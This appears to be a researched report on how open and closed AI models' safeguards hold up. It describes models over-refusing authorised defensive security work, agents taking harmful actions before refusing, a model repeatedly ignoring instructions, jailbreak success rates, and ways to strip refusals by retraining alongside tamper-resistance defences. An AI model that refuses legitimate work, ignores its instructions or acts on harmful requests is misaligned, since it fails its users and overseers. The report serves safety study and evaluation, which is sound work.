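CAISI also tested whether malicious text hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents could take control of a model while it worked for a user. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open models but not for as long as the closed American ones. These results suggest that Z.ai had not neglected security altogether, though protecting a user from outsiders is a different task from refusing the user's requests, and it has obvious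 commercial value.

GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did and gave more relevant detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the results don't show whether the answers would have helped anyone make a weapon. The American models also had their developers' classifiers running, so the comparison doesn't show which developer trained its model better.

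### The same request with different reasons

The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark comes closer to isolating the effect of a stated reason. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, piloted it in 2026 on 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The models ranged from 7 billion parameters to large flagships and came from developers in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates.

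The organisation had listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, and the pilot covered 26 of the list's categories. Each test was a single question, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal. The testers wrote three versions of each request, one stating an intention to cause harm, one giving no purpose, and one giving a benign purpose such as research. They graded nearly 2,500 replies.

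The models complied with 17 per cent of requests when the stated reason was an explicit wish to do harm, and with 42 per cent when it was research. The technical content was identical, so this is more direct evidence than the contrast between CAISI's two cyber tests. It also suggests that the pattern in GLM-5.2 is common and extends well beyond hacking.

The models complied with fewer than half of the requests even when they were framed as research. Subject matter also made a large difference. The models refused around 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Developers have probably trained their models on many more questions about making bombs than about how a group can avoid detection. Questions about avoiding detection also resemble legitimate requests from journalists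 and activists.

Around a third of all replies gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would provide. The models fully refused in 57 per cent of replies. In another 15 per cent, they warned that the request was dangerous and then supplied the content anyway. A grader that looked only for a warning or refusal at the start would have counted both groups as refusals and put the refusal rate at 72 per cent.

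The 27 models included, as a worst case, two copies from which someone had deliberately removed the safety training. Leaving those two out would raise the full-refusal rate only from 57 to about 61 per cent, assuming every model received the same number of prompts.

The pilot found no clear divide between open and closed models. The safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. A model from the Chinese company MiniMax was close behind. The pilot included only four closed models, too few for a general comparison, but Falcon3's result shows that an open release can match a leading closed system on plain requests about terrorism. The result may be less informative about requests that call for more skill, since a weaker model is less able to give dangerous help.

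ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that open models appear to have laxer guardrails against producing antisemitic material than closed ones. It adds that people have also manipulated closed models into producing such material.

### When the model can act

An agent can do some of the harmful work before it refuses, whereas a chatbot that half-refuses may leave out the dangerous part of its answer. In December 2026, Arena published a test of this on 15 open-weight models from several developers. Arena is a company that grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley and is best known for ranking models by users' blind votes.

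Arena searched 180,000 real conversations between people and AI systems and selected 735 requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Each model attempted every request five times in a sandbox with no internet connection or access to real accounts. Other models judged whether each run had helped with the request.

The models complied in about 15 per cent of runs on average, according to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6 per cent, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4 per cent. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2 per cent of runs, even though a MiniMax model had done well in the counter-terrorism pilot. A developer's result on one test is evidently a poor guide to its models' results on another.

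The five attempts show how consistent the refusals were. M3.1 Flash complied at least once with 68.3 per cent of the requests. If each run had been an independent draw with a 44.2 per cent chance of compliance, the figure would have been

1 − (1 − 0.442)⁵ ≈ 0.95,

or 95 per cent. The model therefore tended to treat a given request the same way each time, and it refused nearly a third of them in all five runs. Across the 15 models, the average share of requests that drew at least one compliant run was 28.8 per cent. A test that asks each question once would miss nearly half of these lapses.

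The models complied with 18.9 per cent of fraud requests and 11.6 per cent of cyberattack requests. GLM-5.2 complied far more often with exploit tasks, but Arena had chosen requests that a model plainly ought to refuse. Many of them probably revealed a harmful aim, as CAISI's 30 requests did, whereas ExploitBench tasks do not.

Arena also found that when a model immediately used a tool, it went on to comply in 26.9 per cent of runs, compared with 2.1 per cent when it first replied in words. A model that has already recognised a dangerous request is more likely to begin with an objection, so this doesn't prove that making a model write before it acts would prevent harm. In 29.5 per cent of cases, the model refused only after it had taken some action. That does no damage in a sandbox, but on a real network the first action might be enough to expose data or disrupt a service.

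Arena describes the ranking as a preview. No person followed up on the models' replies. Arena has not yet applied the method to closed models, so the results compare open models only with each other.

Kimi K3.1 Pro does some offensive security work despite its low rate. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (November 2026) reports a test in which models attack 100 private systems built for practice (websites and programming interfaces) without seeing the source code. A model gets credit only if it completes all four stages of an attack. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 12 systems, compared with 21 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 22 for the leader, Claude Opus 5. Kimi must therefore have agreed to attack at least those 12. The score doesn't show whether it failed the others because it refused or because it lacked the skill, which Moonshot says it deliberately reduced.

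Limited skill restrained its predecessor, Kimi K3, more than refusals did in a joint test by AISI and CAISI. NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. But it never gained the ability to run code of its choice in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the most capable American models, tested with their system-level safeguards off, did so in 20 on average.

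### How well GLM-5.3's safeguards held

Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had said it would strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards during the two-week delay. Anthropic tested the released model and published its results in September. Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3's safeguards failed in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated trials, while the same attempts did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. They conclude that Z.ai released the model without meaningful safeguards and that this significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious users.

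Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments believe that open ones are unsafe. It also chose the trials. For both reasons, an independent repeat would be useful, but even the lowest failure rate Anthropic reported would be poor for a safeguard that Z.ai had just spent two weeks strengthening. Both companies could also be right, since training may have made the model refuse plain requests more often without making its refusals hard to get around.

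The Claude models had safeguards on the service around them as well as refusal training, so the comparison can't show how Claude's trained refusals would have held up alone.

The results also do not show that GLM-5.3 is easier to misuse than GLM-5.2. CAISI found GLM-5.2 moderately robust to public jailbreaks, but CAISI's test requests openly stated a malicious purpose, and the model was already inclined to refuse such requests. Because Anthropic and CAISI tested different models in different ways, the difference between their results cannot be attributed to a change in Z.ai's training.

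Two government bodies support Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber skill. CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute put the model's ability to develop exploit code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The failure rates of 64 to 100 per cent, however, come from Anthropic's own trials.

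AsiaOne reports that Irregular, the security firm that tested GLM-5.3 on multi-stage attacks, also found in separate tests that the model repeatedly ignored instructions. A business that hosts the model and tries to restrict its customers through written instructions would therefore probably need a separate filter as well.

### Comparing a model with a service

Most comparisons of open and closed systems, like Anthropic's, are hard to interpret because a closed service's refusals may come from the model or from a classifier. Artificial Analysis's Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, addresses this by separating the model's own refusals from blocks by the service. The index covers 56 models and combines four public tests, including a version of Meta's CyberSecEval, with a new test of whether refusals hold against common adversarial techniques.

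The score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests on similar subjects that it answers. Without the second part, a model that refused everything would come first. Artificial Analysis gives refusals more weight because the harms in the index are so serious. That choice can change the ranking. Suppose one model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and answers 60 per cent of harmless ones, while another refuses 85 per cent and answers 95 per cent. In a simple weighted average, where refusals have weight w, the two are equal when

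95w + 60(1 − w) = 85w + 95(1 − w),

which gives w ≈ 0.78. The second model wins at any lower weight, and the more cautious one wins above it.

The index deliberately starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement or depends heavily on context. This makes the scores easier to defend, but a good score is weak evidence of how a model handles dual-use exploit requests. A model like GLM-5.2, which refuses openly malicious requests but helps with exploit tasks, could score well and still be very useful to an attacker.

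Results from BioTIER, a biology test from the non-profit SecureBio, show how much the service layer can contribute to refusals. Experts with doctorates wrote the test's 542 prompts and sorted them into three groups: the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict; risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss; and harmless or borderline biology that should be open to everyone. For general users, a model should refuse the first two groups and answer the third. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that several closed systems changed noticeably after release.

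| System | Hazardous requests refused | Benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, between two runs | 46% to 74% | Roughly steady |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October to 5 November | Steady at about 99% | 37.3% to 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7, early October to early November | 88.5% to about 80% | Steady at 97% to 99% |

At first, all of Gemini's refusals came from the model. In the later run, almost all were blocks by the service, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a filter. SecureBio also attributes the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to service-level blocks. A comparison between an open model and the closed Opus 5.5 would therefore have depended on when it was run, because Opus 5.5 answered barely a third of the harmless questions in late October but more than half of them a week later.

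An open model's released weights don't change in this way. A refusal rate measured on them applies to every unaltered copy run with the same settings, so outsiders can check it months later. Closed services aren't necessarily well protected, however. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In a public challenge from 16 to 27 November 2026, people tried to break the safeguards of 24 models without knowing which model they were attacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeding. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's family of open models, was the easiest, at 11.4 per cent.

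Even the weakest model therefore resisted almost nine attempts in ten, but an attacker can try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 70 per cent of the time against Nemotron and 3 per cent against Terra. These figures are only rough guides, because people learn from their failures and some requests are harder than others. Gray Swan's rates also can't be compared with Anthropic's 64 to 100 per cent for GLM-5.3, because Gray Swan counts every attempt by every contestant, including clumsy ones.

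A closed model's external safeguards can hide weaknesses in the model's own refusals. OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, including a version with the biological classifiers switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that this version rarely refused in one test, which consisted of requests for help evading biological screening. Earlier OpenAI models tested the same way had not shown this weakness. The versions with full safeguards refused throughout, so testing only the finished service would not have revealed the problem.

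SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied corrected versions on 6 November. With the classifiers still off, the updated model refused every request in the test. OpenAI released Astra on 17 November. If Astra had been an open-weight model and nobody had tested it without the classifiers, people would have downloaded the version that rarely refused.

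## Do refusals survive once users can change the weights?

Refusals usually don't survive. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further or edit its weights, and researchers have repeatedly found that either change can cheaply remove learned refusals. The model keeps most of its other abilities, because refusal training discourages it from using dangerous knowledge but doesn't erase it.

Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to remove them themselves, because one skilled person can alter a copy and upload it for others to download. A defence that would stop an average criminal therefore achieves little unless it also stops the most capable person willing to share an altered model. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Refusals can also weaken by accident,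 when a company trains an open model on its own harmless documents.

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives such changes. Researchers usually measure it by how much retraining the safeguard withstands, counted in tokens of text or in training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a practical defence can only make removing it slower and more expensive.

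### Rehearsing the attack during training

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). The developer starts with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or a method that suppresses a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. The training program then simulates an attack by briefly retraining the model on harmful data, measures how harmful the result is, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less harm. It repeats this hundreds of times with different attacks.

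The objective has two parts, one for resistance and one for usefulness. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ).

- attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over the attacks.
- L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is high when the attacked model has recovered the harmful ability.
- L_retain is high when the original model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, or when its activations on that text drift from their starting values.
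- λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each part counts.

For biology and cybersecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues set λ to 4 for the tamper-resistance loss and 1 for the other loss. A change that lowers the average tamper-resistance loss by 0.1 therefore reduces the weighted total as long as it raises the other loss by less than 0.4.

The choice of L_TR strongly affected the results. When the researchers rewarded the model whenever the attacker's own training went badly, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. They had more success rewarding uncertainty, so that the attacked model spread its predictions over many possible next tokens. This eventually disrupted the simulated attacks from beginning to end.

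The researchers tested TAR on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, using multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. They ran up to 26 attacks in each field, most of them hundreds of steps long, and averaged the results.

| Field | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | Best other method after attack | General knowledge without and with TAR |
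|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

After the attacks, the TAR models still did little better than guessing in two of the three fields, while the other methods lost most of their effect. But TAR lowered the models' general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Few developers would accept such a loss when their competitors can avoid it by not using TAR.

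TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five kinds of attack, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5 per cent against the ordinary Llama model. Refusals are probably harder to protect because a model trained to refuse still knows the answer, so an attacker only has to change how it responds. TAR also reduced the model's rating for conversation from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

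### Making harmful retraining ruin the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, which prepares a model so that retraining it for harm also destroys its general ability. The aim is to make a successful attack worthless, whereas TAR tries to make the attack fail.

SEAM works on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that shows which way to move the weights to increase a loss most quickly. Training moves them the opposite way. Let g_a be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for harmless ones. If an attacker takes a small step of size η to improve the model on harmful examples, the loss on harmless ones changes by about

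−η × (g_a · g_b).

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive and the step also improves the model's ordinary work. When they point in opposite directions, the product is negative, so the loss on harmless examples rises and the model gets worse at everything else. SEAM therefore trains the model to make the gradients oppose each other. The full loss is

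L = L_ul + α × L_up + β × L_sd.

L_sd, the self-destruction term, measures how closely the two gradients align. L_ul pushes the model away from harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model in the process. L_up trains the model to refuse the harmful requests, which also helps keep it stable. α and β set the balance among the three terms.

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM mainly on Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model. Before any attack, the protected model averaged 50.8 per cent on general tests, against 51.6 for the original. It also learned harmless new tasks about as well as the original, which matters because many people choose open models to adapt them. Under the strongest attack, its general score fell below 30 per cent, close to what guessing would score on some tests.

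They counted an attack as successful if the model scored above 10 per cent for harmfulness and still scored above 30 per cent on the general tests. None of the attacks in their main comparison met both conditions. In a separate experiment, they tested attacks that used kinds of harm not covered in SEAM's training. One of the five attacks left the model at 11.7 per cent for harmfulness and 49.7 per cent for general ability, narrowly meeting their definition of success. SEAM still helped, since the same attack left the unprotected model at 27.1 per cent for harmfulness.

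Self-destruction is a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because an attacker who ruins one copy can start again from the original file. Wang and colleagues tested a few attacks adapted to their defence, but leave open whether someone could design retraining that restores a particular harmful skill while preserving general ability. They also haven't shown that SEAM works on very large models.

### Leaving less to recover

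Given the weak results for refusals, developers could instead limit what a model learns by filtering dangerous material out of its pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on text with material related to biological threats removed. The strongest filter removed about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents.

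The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on the biology questions. The researchers then retrained them on biothreat-related scientific papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models protected only by the post-training methods tested. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid those methods but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

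Filtering doesn't prevent a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the filtered models a passage containing each answer. The models did well with these passages, though less well when the researchers added circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. No combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied passages together. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need much help from the model. That is more reassuring for a single fact than for a long project, in which a model could help select and combine many sources.

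They also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false knowledge by adding scientific papers that another model had rewritten to contain errors. This did not reliably improve on filtering and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

How much protection 10,000 steps offers depends on what limits the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data may be harder to get, because the question set and papers they used cost more than $200,000 to create. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they say it's unclear whether a shortage of data would hold attackers back.

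### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Filtering removes dangerous documents from the training data, but the model may still learn some of the subject from what remains. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models normally on filtered text, but after every 50 steps they added one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed documents.

The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20 per cent of the training text, and used the most medical quarter of these for suppression. After pretraining, they retrained each model on medical research papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

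| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then suppression after pretraining | DETER | DETER compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 times |

The advantage grew with the size of the model, and DETER barely affected how well the largest model predicted ordinary text. The method applied after pretraining, which pushes the model's activations on medical text towards a random pattern, helped far less at every size. This suggests that it helps to intervene while the model is still forming its knowledge, although the two methods differ in more than their timing.

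The absolute numbers are less impressive, since two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, or 0.01 per cent of the text used to pretrain the largest model. Retraining eventually undid every method in the comparison. Glarou and Jaggi caution that they haven't shown the trend continues in larger models or applies to truly dangerous subjects. The best open models are hundreds of times larger than the largest one they tested.

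Filtering alone failed here after about 100,000 tokens, although O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance to 300 million. The lower figure is based on how well the model predicts medical papers, and the higher one on how well it answers expert questions. A model can probably get better at predicting papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, while answering expert questions requires particular facts. A developer could therefore make the same safeguard look very strong or very weak by reporting only one of these measures.

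### Does missing knowledge guarantee resistance?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (October 2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that an attacker may not need many steps to recover a harmful ability, even if the model's output gives no clue to the harmful answer at release. They measure what the model reveals by mutual information, which is how much one thing tells you about another and is zero in this case.

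Their simplest counterexample has a single weight. Suppose the input x is always 1 or −1, the harmful answer is x itself, and the model's output is a × x. The developer releases the model with a = 0. Its output is then always zero and reveals nothing about the answer. The training loss is

½ × (a − 1)²,

and its slope at a = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model now gives the right answer every time. It revealed nothing at release, yet the attacker needed only one step.

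Real models are far more complicated, but two sets of weights can still give identical answers to every question and learn at different speeds from the same retraining. A guarantee based only on the answers would have to hold for both sets, so it could be no stronger than the weaker set allows.

Rosati and colleagues then re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that an easy change, which left a model's answers unchanged, could erase or even reverse the filtered model's advantage in their tests. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance of its own, which goes somewhat further than their evidence. They used three runs per condition, all much shorter than the longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues. On questions kept out of the retraining, the filtered model still scored a few points below the unfiltered one, though with so few runs this could be chance.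 They accept that filtering can still be useful, but they object to treating the absence of knowledge as proof that an attack will be slow.

Defences added after pretraining have a worse record. In a March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues found that retraining had consistently undone the leading methods within dozens of steps. Developers of new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers test the same defences, the best resist retraining for only several hundred steps, and those that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because two earlier evaluations had found that it resisted retraining poorly and harmed unrelated abilities.

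Some of this difference is probably unavoidable. Developers of a defence choose which attacks to train and test against, while outsiders can look for the ones they missed. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves found that TAR was less reliable against some forms of retraining that differed from those it was trained to resist.

### Can filtering work for hacking?

Nearly all the evidence for filtering comes from biology and medicine. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering works there because the dangerous knowledge is precise and appears in only a small part of the training text. Hacking skill is harder to isolate because much of the material that teaches it also teaches defence and ordinary programming.

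TAR's cybersecurity result does not clearly provide a counterexample, even though it brought the model's score close to guessing with a smaller drop in general performance than in biology. The cybersecurity test was multiple-choice, and the general test covered school and university subjects. Neither required the model to write a program or find a flaw in one. A model can lose the ability to name an attack technique and still detect that a program fails to check the length of its input.

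Filtering pretraining data also happens too early to control skills that a model develops later. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 started from the same pretrained weights, so any filtering of that data would have been identical for both. Yet after more post-training, GLM-5.3 completed over three times as many of ExploitGym's attack tasks as GLM-5.2. A user who retrains an open model to program better may also make it better at hacking, without intending harm.

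A model used for hacking can often read the material it needs. Someone who wants an exploit usually has the program, and may also have its source code and the patch that fixes the flaw. The filtered biology models did well when given a passage containing the answer, and a hacking model works under similar conditions most of the time. It needs to reason about the code more than remember facts.

A developer could still filter narrow material, such as collections of finished malware, out of the training data and leave exploit-building out of post-training. This might delay the skill or make it less reliable. Moonshot reportedly reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, which suggests that developers have some control over it. But nobody has yet shown that a model can be excellent at programming and poor at building exploits, and stay that way after a determined user retrains it.

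### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI used a method it calls malicious fine-tuning to measure how dangerous the model could become once someone had removed its refusals. For earlier open models, developers had mostly reported how often the published version refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of how an altered version would behave.

In the study, OpenAI took the role of an attacker with machine-learning expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. It used its own training systems and the larger gpt-oss model. OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing, and the resulting version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests. OpenAI then tried to increase the model's skill in biology and in hacking.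 It did not release any of the altered models.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while answering questions, and gave it specialist data. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so OpenAI used its o3 model to insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them.

It compared the result with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "high" level of biological risk, the level at which a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

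The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other three biology tests. One of these was a set of open-ended questions about creating biological threats, on which the released model had scored about zero because it refused to answer. The altered model passed the experts' score of 20 per cent, which shows that the released model had considerable ability on that test that its refusals concealed. But the altered model fell short of experts at finding errors in procedures. On four tests from SecureBio, it matched o3 on average and beat DeepSeek R1 by about 3 to 5 points.

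After OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training, it was generally the strongest of the open models in biology, though often by a small margin. The other models had not received the same training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already get.

The study also gives a reason to doubt that the filtering in gpt-oss worked. OpenAI had removed some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology data sets. To see whether the halving mattered, it trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and did the same with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had learned from the full data sets. The two did about equally well in biology. This is limited evidence against filtering, because halving the data on a subject still leaves half to learn from, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of it.

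For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model could use a command line, security software and the web. OpenAI then tested it on five simulated networks and on professional-level challenges it had not been trained on, and compared it only with o3.

The training made little difference. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Without hints, none of the models completed any of the simulated networks. OpenAI tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, and none added more than four percentage points. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching code in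 private, but so many failures would probably attract attention on a live network.

The released gpt-oss never refused in the cyber tests, so removing its refusals didn't help the attacker there. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2 also refused none of its ten exploit tasks. A lack of general skill at long tasks held gpt-oss back. It managed its time badly, struggled with tools, and abandoned promising approaches too early. Developers have since worked hard to fix these weaknesses for reasons unrelated to hacking.

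OpenAI acknowledges that a real attacker might do better. The company's training sets were small, its tools were simple, and it had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

### Judging the model without its refusals

The study implies that developers deciding whether to release a model should assume users will remove its refusals, and should judge it by what it can do without them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts this more cautiously, saying that developers should test a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model. OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss up to OpenAI's "high" capability level in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach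 "high" in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already did about as well.

A new model can be dangerous even if it adds little to what is already available, because the available models may be dangerous too. OpenAI warns that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could take open models past a critical level. A developer therefore needs to set a fixed limit as well as compare its model with its rivals' models.

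The rule is demanding because the developer has to spend skill and money attacking its own model. A weak attack would make almost any model look safe. As of their March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such a test before release. They recommend testing safeguards against other kinds of alteration as well as retraining, since a safeguard that resists one may fail against another.

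The gpt-oss result also reflects what models could do at the time. In August 2025, OpenAI considered all its own models well below "high" in cybersecurity, and it first gave a model that rating in February 2026. GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, scores between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's cyber index, and both of those models came out after the first "high" rating. Under OpenAI's rule, GLM-5.3 would probably have failed the cyber test before anyone retrained it. Anthropic's trials suggest that GLM-5.3's refusals were easy to get past even in the released version, but stronger refusals would not have changed the result under this rule.

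## Do cyber refusals hinder defenders?

Cyber refusals do hinder defenders, but how much depends heavily on the service and the task. In a comparison published in November 2026, five of seven closed models refused 28 to 62 per cent of the security requests that the researchers considered safe, while three open models refused almost nothing. Filters around the closed models caused nearly all the blocks, rather than refusals trained into their weights.

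### Why attack and defence share requests

A defender who finds an unfamiliar program on a server has to learn what it does, how it hides and how it survives a restart, all of which the person who wrote it also had to know. The defender may also need to paste an intruder's commands into the model, so a request for help stopping an attack can consist mostly of attack code.

In an explanation of Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic sorts cyber work into four categories.

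| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
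| Benign | Log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart, installing patches | Allow, though some blocks will happen by mistake |

Anthropic says that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with whose permission. A model usually can't check either from the text of a request. Anthropic also acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection.

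### Refusals in a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The researchers counted every refusal as an error because the students were all doing authorised work.

Of the three models tested, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent of requests, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 per cent. The overall rate was 12.2 per cent, but it varied by task. The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests about system hardening (closing off unnecessary ways into a computer), 34.3 per cent of those about malware analysis and none of those about log analysis.

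Prompts containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 30.5 per cent of the time, 2.72 times the rate of 11.2 per cent for other prompts. The two groups contained different prompts, and some of those that mentioned exploits probably asked for riskier help, although Campbell and colleagues describe the groups as equivalent in meaning. The published rates also imply that only about 120 prompts contained the sensitive words.

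The models seem to have reacted to a prompt's general resemblance to attacks, which defensive work often has, and not just to sensitive words. The researchers trained a program to predict which prompts the models would refuse. When the program used a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning, it ranked a refused prompt above an accepted one 83 per cent of the time. When it used only the sensitive words and claims of authorisation, that fell to 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

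The models refused 21.8 per cent of prompts in which students said that they were on the defending team or that the competition was authorised, and 11.6 per cent of the others. When the researchers removed the claims of authorisation but kept the technical request, the rate fell to 13.7 per cent. People who write jailbreaks often claim to have permission, so the models may have learned to distrust such claims. Prompts with both a claim of authorisation and a sensitive word had the highest refusal rate, 50 per cent, but judging from the published figures, there were only about ten of them.

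All these rates are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for set phrases, including warnings that something is "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware could easily contain. In a check of 200 replies, the phrase search classed 50 per cent as refusals, compared with 35 per cent for human readers. If the false matches were concentrated in replies about attacks, they would also have exaggerated the effect of the sensitive words.

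### Can current models tell safer requests from riskier ones?

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested ten newer models and also checked whether they refused the right requests. For each of 430 known software flaws and hacking puzzles, they asked for a security analysis explaining the flaw, a proof of concept showing that the flaw is real, and an exploit, making 1,290 separate requests in all.

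One of the flaws was in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. An analysis would describe the faulty function, a proof of concept would make PHP crash, and an exploit could give an attacker remote control of a website's server.

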